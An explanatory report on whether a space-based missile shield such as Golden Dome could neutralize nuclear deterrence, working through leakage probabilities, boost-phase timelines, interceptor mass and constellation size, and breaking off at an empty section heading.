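# Space-based missile defense and whether it could neutralize nuclear deterrence

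## What would a missile shield have to do to end nuclear deterrence?

Space-based missile defense uses weapons in orbit to destroy ballistic missiles in flight, usually in the first minutes after launch, while their engines still burn. The usual design is the space-based interceptor, a satellite that carries a small rocket built to collide with a missile. The United States worked on such weapons in the 1980s under the Strategic Defense Initiative but never deployed them. In 2025 it revived the idea as part of Golden Dome, a program meant to shield the whole country.

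A country that got far ahead of its rivals in industry, through AI or otherwise, could expect to outbuild them in almost every kind of weapon. But a much poorer rival with a few hundred nuclear missiles could still destroy the leading country's cities, so the leading country would have to hold back unless it could stop the missiles. A very large constellation of interceptors might do that, but the first requirement is that it let very few missiles through.

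### Deterrence by second strike

Nuclear deterrence rests on the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a country that an enemy has already attacked. A government that expects retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. To retaliate, the victim needs weapons that survive the attack, fly successfully, and get through any defenses. The number that get through can be far smaller than the number the country owned before the attack. An enemy can reduce the number that get through with a counterforce strike (an attack on nuclear weapons before their owner launches them) or with a missile shield, which intercepts missiles after launch.

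The prospect of even a few warheads getting through seems to be enough to deter. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles, estimates that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, according to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026). By Zhang's account, China stopped enlarging its force in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It began a new buildup after 2011, when its leaders had come to see the United States as the main adversary and doubted that their small force could survive American counterforce weapons and missile defenses.

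Many people in Washington see the same buildup as a rush to parity, and Zhang's reading relies on what Chinese leaders and officials have said about themselves. But the motive is not unique to China. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggest that the wish to keep a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states are modernizing.

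### What the shield would face

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are land-based rockets that carry warheads more than 5,500 km. Some stand in silos, which are hardened underground tubes. An enemy knows where the silos are, so Russia and the United States keep these missiles ready to launch before incoming warheads land, and China is developing the satellites and radars to do the same. Other ICBMs ride on trucks, which an attacker has to find first, and submarines carrying ballistic missiles are even harder to find. Bombers are slow but can turn back. They drop bombs or release cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft. A satellite designed to hit a rising rocket offers no protection against bombs or cruise missiles.

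The table below gives launchers and warheads as of January 2026. The totals are Kristensen and Korda's estimates. The silo and truck figures are sums of the separate missile types, and those for Russia also draw on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| | Silo ICBMs | Mobile ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Nuclear bombers | Warheads deployed | Warheads in stockpile |
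|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | 0 | 280 | 65 | 1,770 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 126 | 198 | 208 | 60 | 1,796 | 4,400 |
| China | 343 | 132 | 72 | 20 | about 34 | 620 |

The Chinese row counts launchers, including empty silos. The US Defense Department thinks China has loaded more than 100 missiles into the roughly 320 silos in its three new fields. China also stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, so the figure of 34 applies to an ordinary day, not a war. About 480 of the 620 warheads are for ICBMs and submarine missiles. Most of the rest are for a missile with a range of about 4,000 km, too short to reach the continental United States. The Defense Department expects the stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

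Missiles and warheads have to be counted separately because one missile can carry several warheads, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), and send each to a different target. Russia's 324 ICBMs carry about 892 warheads. Its largest type, the Voevoda, has room for ten and probably carries five. American submarine-launched missiles can hold eight and usually carry four or five, while each American ICBM carries one. Both countries have room for more warheads on their missiles and hold warheads in reserve that they could add. New START, the treaty that capped their deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia has said it will keep to the limits for now.

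### Three chances to stop a missile

The first chance to intercept a missile comes in the boost phase, while its engines burn. This phase lasts four to five minutes for a liquid-fuel missile and about three for a solid-fuel one (Lamb and Grego, 2025, *Golden Dome*). The bright exhaust is easy to see from space. Every warhead is still aboard, so a single hit can stop as many as ten.

The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop. The warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. This gives the defense more time, but the target is harder. The missile has released its warheads along with spent parts and perhaps decoys, and they all coast together because there is no air to slow the lighter objects. The existing American homeland defense works in this phase, using 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California.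 Lamb and Grego, who led the American Physical Society's study and oppose Golden Dome, write that nobody has solved the problem of telling warheads from decoys.

The terminal phase starts when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, at about 100 km, and lasts less than a minute. Interceptors used in this phase have to be very close to whatever they protect, so terminal defense is a poor way to cover a continent.

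The boost phase is the best time to strike a missile, but only for an interceptor that starts near the launch site. Many Russian and Chinese launch sites lie deep inland, so ships and aircraft cannot safely wait nearby. The case for putting interceptors in orbit is that satellites can pass over these sites.

### How many may get through

Suppose that a rival launches 300 missiles with one warhead each. This attack is somewhat smaller than China could mount if it armed and fired all its ICBMs. The calculation that follows is this report's own, and it assumes that all 300 missiles work and that the shield has the same chance of stopping each one.

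Leakage is the share of attacking warheads that get past a defense. Against 300 warheads, a shield that stops 95 percent has a leakage of 5 percent and lets 15 through. If the outcome for each warhead is independent of the others, the chance of stopping all 300 is *p*³⁰⁰, where *p* is the chance of stopping any one warhead. Setting that equal to one half gives *p* = 0.9977. An even chance that no warhead arrives therefore requires a shield that stops each one with a probability of about 99.8 percent, or fails roughly once in 430 attempts.

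| Chance of stopping each missile | Average number arriving out of 300 | Chance that none of 300 arrives | Chance that none of 10 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million | 60% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 90% |
| 99.77% | 0.7 | 50% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 99% |

Requiring that no warheads arrive may be too strict a standard. A ruthless enough government might accept the loss of a few cities to disarm its main rival. But relaxing the standard helps surprisingly little. For a 50 percent chance that no more than three warheads arrive, the shield must still stop each missile with a probability of about 98.8 percent.

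Missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) make defense harder because each one that gets through can release several warheads. Leaving out submarines under repair, Russia has about 500 ballistic missiles carrying about 1,600 warheads. If a boost-phase shield stopped 95 percent of those missiles, the 25 that escaped would release about 80 warheads.

No missile defense has come near a 99.8 percent success rate in war. By Lamb and Grego's figures, Israel, the United States and their allies stopped 70 to 80 percent of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in April and October 2024, and they had warning and time to prepare. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot interceptor seems to have had a 9 to 25 percent chance of a kill per shot, possibly less. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999), the source of that estimate, attributes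 the low rate partly to badly made Iraqi missiles that broke up and swerved by accident. Both cases involved different weapons and targets, so we can't use them to predict how well an orbital interceptor would perform.

### Why more interceptors may not be enough

A defender could fire several interceptors at each missile. Suppose each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, roughly what designers hoped for when Wilkening was writing. If the misses are independent, the chance that four shots all miss is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The shield then has a 99.84 percent chance of stopping each missile and a 62 percent chance of stopping all 300. That takes 1,200 interceptors, all within reach of the launch at the right moment, which seems possible for a rich enough country.

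It depends heavily on the misses being independent, though. Suppose the sensors never get a good track on a missile, or the command network fails to pass the track on. Then all four shots miss together, and so would forty. Wilkening calls this a common mode failure, and he builds it into a formula for the chance of stopping one target:

*K* = *T* × [1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ]

Here *k* is the chance that a single shot hits, *n* is the number of shots, and *T* is the chance that no shared failure causes them all to fail. Extra shots push the part in brackets toward 1, but they cannot raise *K* above *T*. If *T* is 99 percent, then even with unlimited interceptors, an average of three missiles in 300 would get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be 5 percent.

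Shared faults can also go undetected for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a flight test of an American ground-based interceptor that reportedly failed because of a battery problem. Every interceptor in the fleet apparently had the same problem, which earlier tests had not revealed because they put less strain on the hardware.

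A fault of that kind could disable the shield against all 300 missiles at once. Suppose a shield works perfectly 19 times in 20 and fails completely the other time. It too stops 95 percent of missiles on average, but it has a 95 percent chance of stopping all 300, compared with one in five million if failures are independent. It also has a 5 percent chance of letting all 300 warheads through. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much extra interceptors can help and leaves out the chance of total failure, although it understates the chance that nothing gets through.

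Even if a shield met the standard, its owner would have trouble proving it. To be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 430 attempts, the owner would need about 1,300 realistic tests in a row without a miss. No country has run nearly that many tests against ICBMs, and the rival would not reveal its countermeasures in advance.

### Three goals that debates confuse

People who disagree about whether missile defense "works" often have different jobs in mind for it.

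For most of the past three decades, the official goal of American missile defense was to stop a few missiles from a small state, or an accidental launch by a large one. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 called for defense against a "limited" attack. Wilkening reports that planners at the time required 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack of 4 to 20 warheads. The last column of the table shows why this is a much easier problem. Against ten missiles, a shield with a 99 percent probability of stopping each one has a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. Even so, the American Physical Society's study judged the ability of current American systems against North Korean ICBMs to be low, and likely to stay low for 15 years.

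Damage limitation is a different goal from ending deterrence. It means reducing the harm from a nuclear attack without preventing all of it. The 95 percent shield would succeed by this standard because it would stop 285 of the 300 warheads, greatly benefiting the people it protected if war came anyway. But at up to a million deaths per warhead, the other 15 could kill 15 million people, so the rival would still have a second strike.

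Ending deterrence means removing a major power's ability to retaliate, which requires a defense that is something like 99.8 percent effective. The defending government would also have to believe that figure before the war starts, when it has only tests and simulations to go on. According to the American Physical Society's study, any defense against nuclear-armed ICBMs gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, while rivals react to it from the start.

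American policy has drifted from the first of these jobs toward the others. Congress struck the word "limited" from the law in 2016, and Golden Dome's stated aim is to defend against any adversary, including Russia and China. Lamb and Grego call this a break with a long bipartisan consensus that deterrence, not defense, should deal with the Russian and Chinese arsenals. The new aim includes no standard for how much leakage would count as success, so the program could end up anywhere between damage limitation and an attempt to disarm a rival. The required interception rate would fall if a counterforce strike first left the shield fewer than 300 missiles to face. With 30 surviving missiles, the shield would need about a 97.7 percent chance of stopping each one to have an even chance of stopping them all.

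## How would an interceptor in orbit reach a missile in time?

A shield can achieve any of these interception rates only if its interceptors reach the missiles while the engines are still burning. Solid-fuel ICBMs typically burn for 170 to 190 seconds, and heavy liquid-fuel ones for about 250. The defense uses the first part of that time to detect the launch and work out where the missile is going before it can fire. The remaining time largely determines how fast an interceptor must fly, and therefore how much it weighs.

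### One engagement, second by second

A missile's burn time is the number of seconds from launch until its last main engine stops. The release time is the number of seconds from the missile's launch until the defense fires an interceptor at it. The intercept window, which is how long the interceptor has to reach the missile, is the burn time minus the release time.

The American Physical Society's study estimated these times for two North Korean ICBMs. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about as long as the solid-fuel missiles of the United States, Russia and probably China, so it is a fair stand-in for them. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for longer than the liquid-fuel missiles that earlier American studies assumed, which makes it an easier target.

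| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 30 | 45 |
| Release time with no time to decide | 45 | 65 |
| Release time with 30 seconds to decide | 75 | 95 |
| Latest hit that protects Alaska | 145 | 260 |
| Latest hit that protects the northern states | 155 | 275 |
| Latest hit that protects the rest of the continental US | 165 | 285 |
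| Engines stop | 170 | 289 |

If the defense fires as soon as it can, the interceptor has 125 seconds to reach the solid-fuel missile and 224 seconds to reach the liquid-fuel one. If a liquid-fuel missile burned for 250 seconds, the interceptor would have 185 seconds.

Early-warning satellites look for the infrared glow of a missile's exhaust. They cannot reliably detect a solid-fuel missile until it has climbed to about 7 km, above most clouds, some 30 seconds after launch. A liquid-fuel missile climbs more slowly, so detection takes longer. Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward* (2026), a contractor's account of the same engagement, says the satellites alert the defense "in seconds", which may be true once the missile is detectable.

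Tracking takes another 15 seconds. At 45 seconds the defense has a rough firing solution, meaning an estimate of where the missile will be and which interceptor can get there. But the missile has moved less than 10 km since the satellites first saw it, and it could still turn out to be a shorter-range missile or a decoy.

Firing at this point means firing almost automatically. A mistake could be very serious, because interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would often meet it over China, and any that missed would come down in China or Russia. Waiting 30 seconds would help, but it would use up about a quarter of the window. By then, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026), the missile has traveled about 70 km and its first stage has burned out. The defense can tell whether the missile burns solid or liquid fuel and has a much better idea of its course.

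Some companies hope that software can shorten these steps. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm and defense contractor, proposes "human-on-the-loop" control in *Brilliant Swarms Is a Space-Based Missile Defense System*. The phrase usually means that software acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Wright doubts that firing sooner would be wise even if software made it possible. The early estimates are so uncertain that an interceptor would need extra fuel to correct its course, and the defense might waste one of the few interceptors within reach. The American Physical Society's group was a little more open to the idea, allowing that better sensors and machine learning might give the interceptor more time to fly, though it did not estimate how much. Two of its members, Priedhorsky and Wells, have since returned to the subject in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor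 Launch Strategies* (2026).

Once the defense fires, the interceptor's rocket burns for roughly 30 to 45 seconds and can steer toward a corrected meeting point during the burn. The rocket then drops away, and the part that hits the missile continues alone. By now the missile is moving at up to 6 km/s, still accelerating and perhaps swerving. The interceptor has to shift its aim from the missile's huge, bright exhaust plume to its dim body, which probably requires a lidar (a laser rangefinder). In the last 10 seconds, it must be able to turn at 15 g with a response lag of less than a tenth of a second. As of the American Physical Society's 2025 study, nobody had demonstrated a solution to this final homing problem.

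### What happens if the hit comes late

A missile's range depends on its speed when the engines stop, and the last few seconds of burning contribute a lot. *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025), a companion note to the American Physical Society's study, describes a model of the Hwasong-18 in which the third stage burns for the final 40 seconds of powered flight and supplies about a fifth of the missile's total speed, before losses to gravity and air resistance.

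An interceptor that stops a missile's engines before they would normally burn out makes the warhead fall short. Wright calculates that a solid-fuel missile with a range of 10,000 km would still fly about 8,000 km if its thrust ended 4 seconds early, far enough to reach the northwestern United States from North Korea. Ending the thrust 5 seconds early would cut the range to 7,500 km. To protect Alaska, the interceptor has to hit about 12 seconds before burnout by Wright's estimate, or 25 seconds by the American Physical Society's. The defense generally doesn't know the missile's target when it fires the interceptor, so it has to plan for the earlier deadlines.

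Even a timely hit will destroy the rocket but probably leave the warhead intact. The warhead would then fall short of its target, somewhere along its route. For a North Korean missile, that could mean China, Russia, Canada, or a part of the United States closer to the launch site. The warhead might explode there, or explode when the interceptor hits if its designers built it to do so. The American Physical Society's group calls this the shortfall problem and thinks it may have no technical solution. The group adds that the warhead would probably land in a thinly populated area, and that this would happen during a nuclear war. The result would be much better for the United States than for the countries under the flight path.

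On a missile with several warheads, a small upper stage called a bus usually releases them one at a time after the engines stop, which can take several minutes. Booz Allen counts this "ascent phase" as a further chance to intercept. Hitting the bus might throw the warheads off their targets, but they would already have enough speed to reach the United States. Wright cites Ashton Carter, who studied the question for Congress in 1984, before he became defense secretary, and thought the value of hitting the bus was "very unclear". A missile with one warhead doesn't need a bus. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, looked at a dozen missiles in 2011 and found that they could release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of their engines stopping.

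### What the satellite carries

An interceptor satellite has three parts. The kill vehicle finds the missile and rams it. The booster is the rocket that pushes the kill vehicle out of its orbit toward the meeting point. The lifejacket is the surrounding satellite, which supplies power and communications and protects the other two parts until they leave it behind.

Wright estimates the mass of a kill vehicle from its components. He allows 6.6 kg for sensors, 14.5 kg for the steering thrusters and their fuel system, and about 9.5 kg for the electronics, battery and frame, then rounds the total to 30 kg. Some of these figures favor the defense by assuming light components. He allows 3.5 kg for the infrared camera that has to see dim targets, based on scaling up one that flew on Clementine, a lightweight lunar probe launched in 1994. The National Research Council had estimated about 15 kg for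 a camera with optics of the same size. The mass of the thrusters is harder to reduce. The lightest suitable ones he could find on the market weigh 3.3 kg each, and a kill vehicle needs four.

The kill vehicle also needs propellant to correct its course, because an accelerating missile won't be exactly where the defense predicted. It must be able to change its velocity by about 2.5 km/s as it approaches, the same figure that several earlier studies reached for solid-fuel targets. Carrying that much propellant, and the tanks to hold it, brings the kill vehicle's mass to about 95 kg, not including a booster.

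### How mass grows with speed

An interceptor in low orbit already moves at nearly 8 km/s, but that speed only carries it around its orbit. To reach a missile off to one side, its rocket has to add speed in a new direction, and the amount it adds is called the burnout velocity.

A rocket has to push the propellant it has not burned yet as well as its payload, so its mass grows exponentially with the speed it must gain. The rocket equation gives the relationship:

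*R* = *e*^(*v*/*u*)

Here *R* is the rocket's fueled mass divided by its empty mass, *v* is the burnout velocity, *u* is the exhaust speed, and *e* is about 2.718. If the exhaust leaves at 2.8 km/s, *R* is about 4 for a burnout velocity of 4 km/s, 9 for 6 km/s and 17 for 8 km/s, so each extra 2 km/s roughly doubles the rocket's fueled mass.

Those ratios leave out the mass of the tanks. Wright assumes that the booster's tanks and structure weigh a tenth as much as its propellant and that the exhaust speed is 2.75 km/s. On those assumptions, a single stage cannot exceed about 6.6 km/s even with no payload, by this report's calculation. Designers get past this limit by using two stages and dropping the first when it is empty.

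Extra speed also buys less distance than one might expect, because the interceptor needs time to build it up. If it accelerates steadily and then coasts, it travels

*d* = *vt* × (1 − *v*/2*at*)

where *t* is the flight time and *a* is the acceleration. The distance is measured from where the satellite would have been had it stayed in orbit.

The following examples are also this report's own arithmetic, based on the American Physical Society's standard interceptor, which accelerates at 10 g to a burnout velocity of 4 km/s. Suppose the defense fires it at a Hwasong-18 without taking any time to decide. To hit the missile 5 seconds before the missile burns out, the interceptor has 120 seconds and can reach about 400 km. Doubling its burnout velocity to 8 km/s extends the reach to only about 630 km, while the mass ratio rises from 4 to 17, so building ever faster interceptors gains little. An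 earlier American Physical Society study, from 2003, found that 4 km/s gave the lowest total mass in orbit for its baseline design.

The time available makes a bigger difference. Allowing 30 seconds to decide cuts the reach of the 4 km/s interceptor from 400 km to 280 km. Against the slow-burning Hwasong-15, the same interceptor could reach about 800 km. If the reach is shorter, the satellites must be closer together and the constellation larger. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) names the target's burn time as a key factor in the size and cost of a constellation. A rival can shorten that time by building missiles that burn faster.

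### Could an 80 kg satellite do the job?

In March 2025 Booz Allen presented a design called Brilliant Swarms, with 1,000 to 2,000 satellites orbiting at altitudes of 300 to 600 km. The presenters included Trey Obering, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency from 2004 to 2008. Each satellite would weigh 40 to 80 kg, and a large part of the design's appeal was that light satellites need fewer launches.

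Wright, who works at MIT, submitted his analysis of the design to the journal *Science & Global Security* in January 2026. His first objection is that the fueled kill vehicle alone, at 95 kg, outweighs the heaviest of the proposed satellites, leaving no mass for the booster or lifejacket.

Wright then calculates what the satellites would have to weigh. The company had described 2,000 of them in 20 near-polar orbits, flying in groups of five. To leave no gaps over China, Iran and everything farther north, each group would have to cover a circle with a radius of 950 km. Wright assumes a missile that burns for 180 seconds, a defense that takes 30 seconds to decide, and a hit 5 seconds before burnout. The interceptor has 100 seconds to reach the missile. Even if it accelerated the whole way at the 15 g he assumes for the booster, it would cover only 735 km, so it could not reach the edge of the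 circle however much fuel it carried.

Wright next considers an easier case, in which the same 2,000 satellites are evenly spaced instead of grouped, so each needs to cover a radius of only 500 km. The missile burns out at an altitude of about 200 km, so an interceptor orbiting at 300 km also has to descend 100 km, which makes the trip 510 km. Covering that distance in 100 seconds requires a burnout velocity of 6.6 km/s. With a two-stage booster, the interceptor has a mass of 1,775 kg, nearly 19 times that of its kill vehicle. Wright adds 40 percent for the lifejacket, less than the 50 percent in earlier studies, which brings the satellite to 2,490 kg.

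| Satellite mass needed (kg) | Groups of five, 30 s to decide | Groups of five, no time to decide | Evenly spaced, 30 s to decide | Evenly spaced, no time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit during boost phase | impossible | 19,900 | 2,490 | 855 |
| Hit within 30 s after burnout | 10,900 | 2,620 | 745 | 500 |

The 2,490 kg figure applies to one layout and one set of timings, so it is not a minimum for every orbital interceptor. The American Physical Society's group assumed about 600 kg for a satellite with a 4 km/s interceptor. But all these figures are several times greater than 80 kg, and the gap doesn't depend much on Wright's estimate for the kill vehicle. In his formulas, the satellite's mass is proportional to the kill vehicle's mass without propellant. By this report's arithmetic, an 80 kg satellite in the evenly spaced layout would need a kill vehicle of about 1 kg before fueling,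 or 3 kg if the defense fired without taking time to decide. Both are less than the 13 kg that Wright's four thrusters alone weigh.

A lighter satellite could still hit missiles that passed close by. Wright considers a 240 kg satellite, three times the top of Booz Allen's range, with a burnout velocity of about 1.45 km/s. Even if the defense fired immediately, each satellite would cover a radius of only 150 km. In the evenly spaced layout, 2,000 of them would leave about three quarters of the sky open at a latitude of 45 degrees. An attacker could track the satellites and launch through the gaps, so Wright treats partial coverage as no coverage. Even a country under attack, which can't freely choose when to launch, would not have to wait long for a gap.

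When Wright asked for more information, company representatives told him that some details from the press conference might change. In its description of the system, Booz Allen says it can adjust the constellation's size and orbits to suit a budget or a particular threat, and lists boost-phase interception among the uses. Heavier or more numerous satellites could address Wright's objection, but they would also remove much of the saving that made the design attractive.

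### Lasers, decoys and the midcourse phase

A laser beam would cover 1,000 km in about three thousandths of a second, but it would have to stay on the missile long enough to damage it. In its 2003 study, the American Physical Society estimated that a well-focused 3-megawatt laser would need 5 to 20 seconds, and that its range would be about 600 km against a liquid-fuel missile and 300 km against a solid-fuel one. By early 2025 the US Army and Navy had fielded lasers of 10 to 60 kilowatts, at most a fiftieth of that power, which took some seconds to disable even a drone. The Missile Defense Agency had backed away from developing laser weapons. The society's 2025 report found widespread agreement that no laser on an aircraft, drone or satellite would be capable within 15 years of destroying ICBMs in the boost phase.

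The defense could instead gain time by waiting for the midcourse phase. *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026), by two MIT physicists, puts the time available to an orbital interceptor at perhaps 15 minutes, compared with less than three in the boost phase. By this report's rough straight-line estimate, which ignores gravity, Wright's slow, light 240 kg satellite could reach about 1,300 km in 15 minutes, compared with 140 km in the 100 seconds of his boost-phase case. Fewer satellites could then cover the same area. The US Space Force wants interceptors that work in both phases, according to its acquisition arm, Space Systems Command.

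But waiting gives the missile time to release its decoys, which can be as simple as metal-coated plastic balloons. The decoys don't have to look like warheads, because the attacker can disguise the warhead instead, for example by putting it inside a balloon and releasing it among empty ones. A big enough balloon also makes it hard for a kill vehicle to hit the warhead squarely. Alternatively, the attacker can give each object a different shape, coating and temperature so that the warhead doesn't stand out.

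A defense that shoots at everything soon runs out of interceptors. The best way to pick out the warhead is probably to watch the whole cloud of objects for a long time, using radar and infrared sensors together. Putting the interceptors in orbit doesn't make the objects easier to tell apart. Wright points out that it could even make this harder, because an interceptor that attacks early in the midcourse phase leaves the sensors less time to watch.

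It is uncertain how well real decoys would work, because countries keep their designs secret. US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested an ICBM. North Korea has since shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. If it did this with the last stage of an ICBM, some of the pieces could resemble a warhead on radar. Decoys that imitate a warhead might need flight tests, which other countries could observe. But if a balloon hides the warhead instead, engineers could probably test the balloon on the ground, where other countries would not see it.

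Booz Allen expects AI on the satellites to help identify targets. Better software can find differences that people or older programs miss, but only if the sensors recorded them, and the attacker has considerable control over what the sensors detect.

Against an enemy with poor decoys, midcourse interceptors in orbit could still destroy some of the warheads that got past a boost-phase defense. But the two layers can interfere with each other. If a boost-phase interceptor destroys the rocket above the atmosphere but not the warhead, debris may travel with the warhead and confuse the next layer's sensors. The collision may also set the warhead tumbling, which makes it harder for another kill vehicle to recognize and hit.

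## How many interceptors must orbit for one to be in reach?

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and cannot stay above a missile field. An interceptor that can reach 400 km in any direction stays in range of a given silo for less than two minutes. By the time it completes an orbit, the Earth has turned and the silo is no longer under its path. To keep one interceptor in range at all times, the defense needs many others in orbit to take its place.

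The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must orbit for one to be within reach of a launch. *Space Based Interceptor Scaling*, by Canavan, a Los Alamos physicist who was a leading advocate of these weapons, uses the term this way. Stein and colleagues, who sized constellations against North Korean, Chinese and Russian missiles for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, use it for the inverse, the share of interceptors that are available. Canavan's definition is easier to work with. A ratio of 250 under that definition is 0.4 percent under the other. Critics and supporters of these weapons use much the same geometry.

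### From a circle to a constellation

If an interceptor reached its burnout velocity instantly, its range would be that velocity multiplied by the length of the intercept window. It could hit any missile inside a circle of that radius, which moves with the satellite.

The constellation has to fill a much larger area with these circles. A satellite whose orbit tilts 43 degrees from the equator never goes farther north or south than 43 degrees of latitude. If no enemy missile will start from farther north than that, the satellites can stay within the band between 43 degrees north and 43 degrees south, which is 68 percent of the Earth's surface. In general the band has an area of 4π*R*² sin *L*, where *R* is now the Earth's radius (6,378 km) and *L* is the highest latitude the defense has to cover. Dividing the area of the band by the area of one circle gives the absentee ratio:

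*A* = 4*R*² sin *L* / (*vW*)²

Here *v* is the burnout velocity and *W* is the intercept window. To get the size of the constellation, multiply by the number of missiles in the salvo, *m*, and by the number of shots at each, *n*. If the missiles start from an area of radius *r* instead of a single point, interceptors slightly farther away can also reach some of them, so *r* is added to the reach:

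*N* = *m* × *n* × 4*R*² sin *L* / (*vW* + *r*)²

With one shot per missile, this formula reproduces Stein and colleagues' published results. They adapted their model from one that Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990.

In their North Korean case, four mobile missiles launch together from one base. Each burns for 100 seconds, and the defense fires 30 seconds after launch, which leaves 70 seconds to intercept them. An interceptor with a burnout velocity of 4 km/s can travel 280 km in that time. The northern edge of North Korea is at 42.9 degrees latitude, whose sine is 0.68, and the launch area is too small to affect the result. The absentee ratio is about 1,410, so stopping four missiles takes about 5,600 interceptors, assuming none miss.

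North Korea may not be able to build a missile that burns so quickly. Stein and colleagues chose the 100-second burn to show how much burn time matters. If the missiles burned for 190 seconds, the window would be 160 seconds, each interceptor's reach would be 640 km, and about 1,100 interceptors would have to orbit for one to be in reach.

### What each second costs

The window is squared in the formula because it sets the radius of a circle, and the size of the constellation depends on the circle's area. Halving the window therefore quadruples the constellation. The table shows the same four-missile attack with different timings. The three smaller figures for the 100-second burn come from Stein and colleagues, and the rest were calculated for this report with the same formula.

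| Release time | Interceptors needed, 100 s burn | Interceptors needed, 190 s burn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 3,830 | 900 |
| 30 s | 5,646 | 1,080 |
| 45 s | 9,141 | 1,320 |
| 75 s | 44,000 | 2,100 |

Delay increases the number of interceptors needed far more when the missile burns fast. Releasing them at 75 seconds instead of 45 adds about 60 percent to the constellation for the slower-burning missile and nearly quintuples it for the faster-burning one. The bottom row matches the American Physical Society's timeline for a solid-fuel missile with 30 seconds to decide. A release time of 15 seconds would require a breakthrough in sensors and almost complete automation. Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

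Doubling the interceptor's speed should cut the constellation to a quarter, as doubling the window would. But faster interceptors are heavier. Stein and colleagues estimate about 0.7 tonnes per satellite for a 4 km/s interceptor and 5.4 tonnes for an 8 km/s one. In the North Korean case with a 30-second release, going from 4 to 8 km/s therefore reduces the number of satellites from 5,646 to 1,413 but nearly doubles their total mass.

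The model understates the number of interceptors needed because it ignores the time they take to accelerate. At 10 g, the acceleration the American Physical Society assumed, reaching 4 km/s takes about 40 seconds, more than half of the 70-second window. By this report's arithmetic, including acceleration time would cut each interceptor's reach from 280 km to about 200 km and raise the number needed from 5,646 to about 11,000. The correction is smaller for missiles that burn longer.

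### One on average, or one at all times?

Dividing the total area to be covered by the area one interceptor can reach gives the number needed to have one in reach on average. But the attacker can choose when to launch, so the constellation must be large enough for the moment when the fewest interceptors are in reach. If the satellites were scattered at random with an average of one in reach, none would be in reach about 37 percent of the time. Spacing them evenly greatly reduces these gaps, but the circles they cover must overlap to leave no gaps at all, so even the best pattern needs about a fifth more interceptors than the division gives.

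Real orbits waste even more satellites. Wright's evenly spaced layout needs 2,000 satellites, each with a reach of 500 km, to leave no gaps. Dividing the Earth's surface by the area each satellite covers gives only about 650. His orbits all converge near the poles, where the satellites crowd together, so the constellation has to be large enough to close the gaps over the south of China and Iran, where they are more spread out. Many places then have two or three interceptors in reach, but the attacker can avoid those places.

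The number of interceptors needed depends just as much on reach in Wright's calculations. He finds that if each interceptor could cover only 150 km, like those on his 240 kg satellite, it would take about 14,000 to leave no gaps. Even that many could engage only one missile at a time from any given place across most of the area they covered.

Satellites spend more time near the northern and southern limits of their orbits than near the equator, so a defender concerned with only one region can increase coverage there by tilting the orbits to put those limits over the enemy's missiles. Canavan estimates that this could have increased the density of satellites over the Soviet Union by a factor of two or three. This is probably the largest saving that the simple formula leaves out, but a constellation designed for one country's latitude will provide less coverage, or none, at another's.

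### Firing before the track is good

The defense could try to start the window sooner by firing earlier. Priedhorsky and Wells propose launching interceptors as soon as the defense identifies the threat, before it knows the precise trajectory, then correcting the intercept point as tracking improves. Their simulations indicate that interceptors launched this way can be productive, and they think this could substantially reduce the density of interceptors needed.

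Firing interceptors 30 seconds after the missile's launch instead of 75 might save more than 60 percent of the constellation. This report's own calculations assume a solid-fuel missile that burns for 170 seconds, an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g to 4 km/s, a hit 5 seconds before burnout, and satellites covering latitudes up to 42.9 degrees. The absentee ratio is about 1,400 when firing at 75 seconds, about 700 at 45 seconds, and about 530 at 30 seconds, which is when satellites can first reliably see the missile.

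That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the interceptor sets off at full thrust in the right direction. At 30 seconds nobody knows the right direction, and the extra propellant that Wright expects for corrections could cancel the gain. Priedhorsky and Wells propose a highly throttleable motor to address this. Presumably the interceptor could then start gently toward the general area and save most of its propellant until the track improved, but it would also travel less far in the same time.

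Priedhorsky and Wells's approach depends on robust early detection of a launch, the hardest part of the problem, which they call a significant technical challenge and do not try to solve. Clouds hide a missile during its first few kilometers, and a better interceptor would not change that. Early firing could shrink a constellation by perhaps half, but the number of interceptors needed would still grow with the size of the attack in the same way.

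### Why the published numbers disagree

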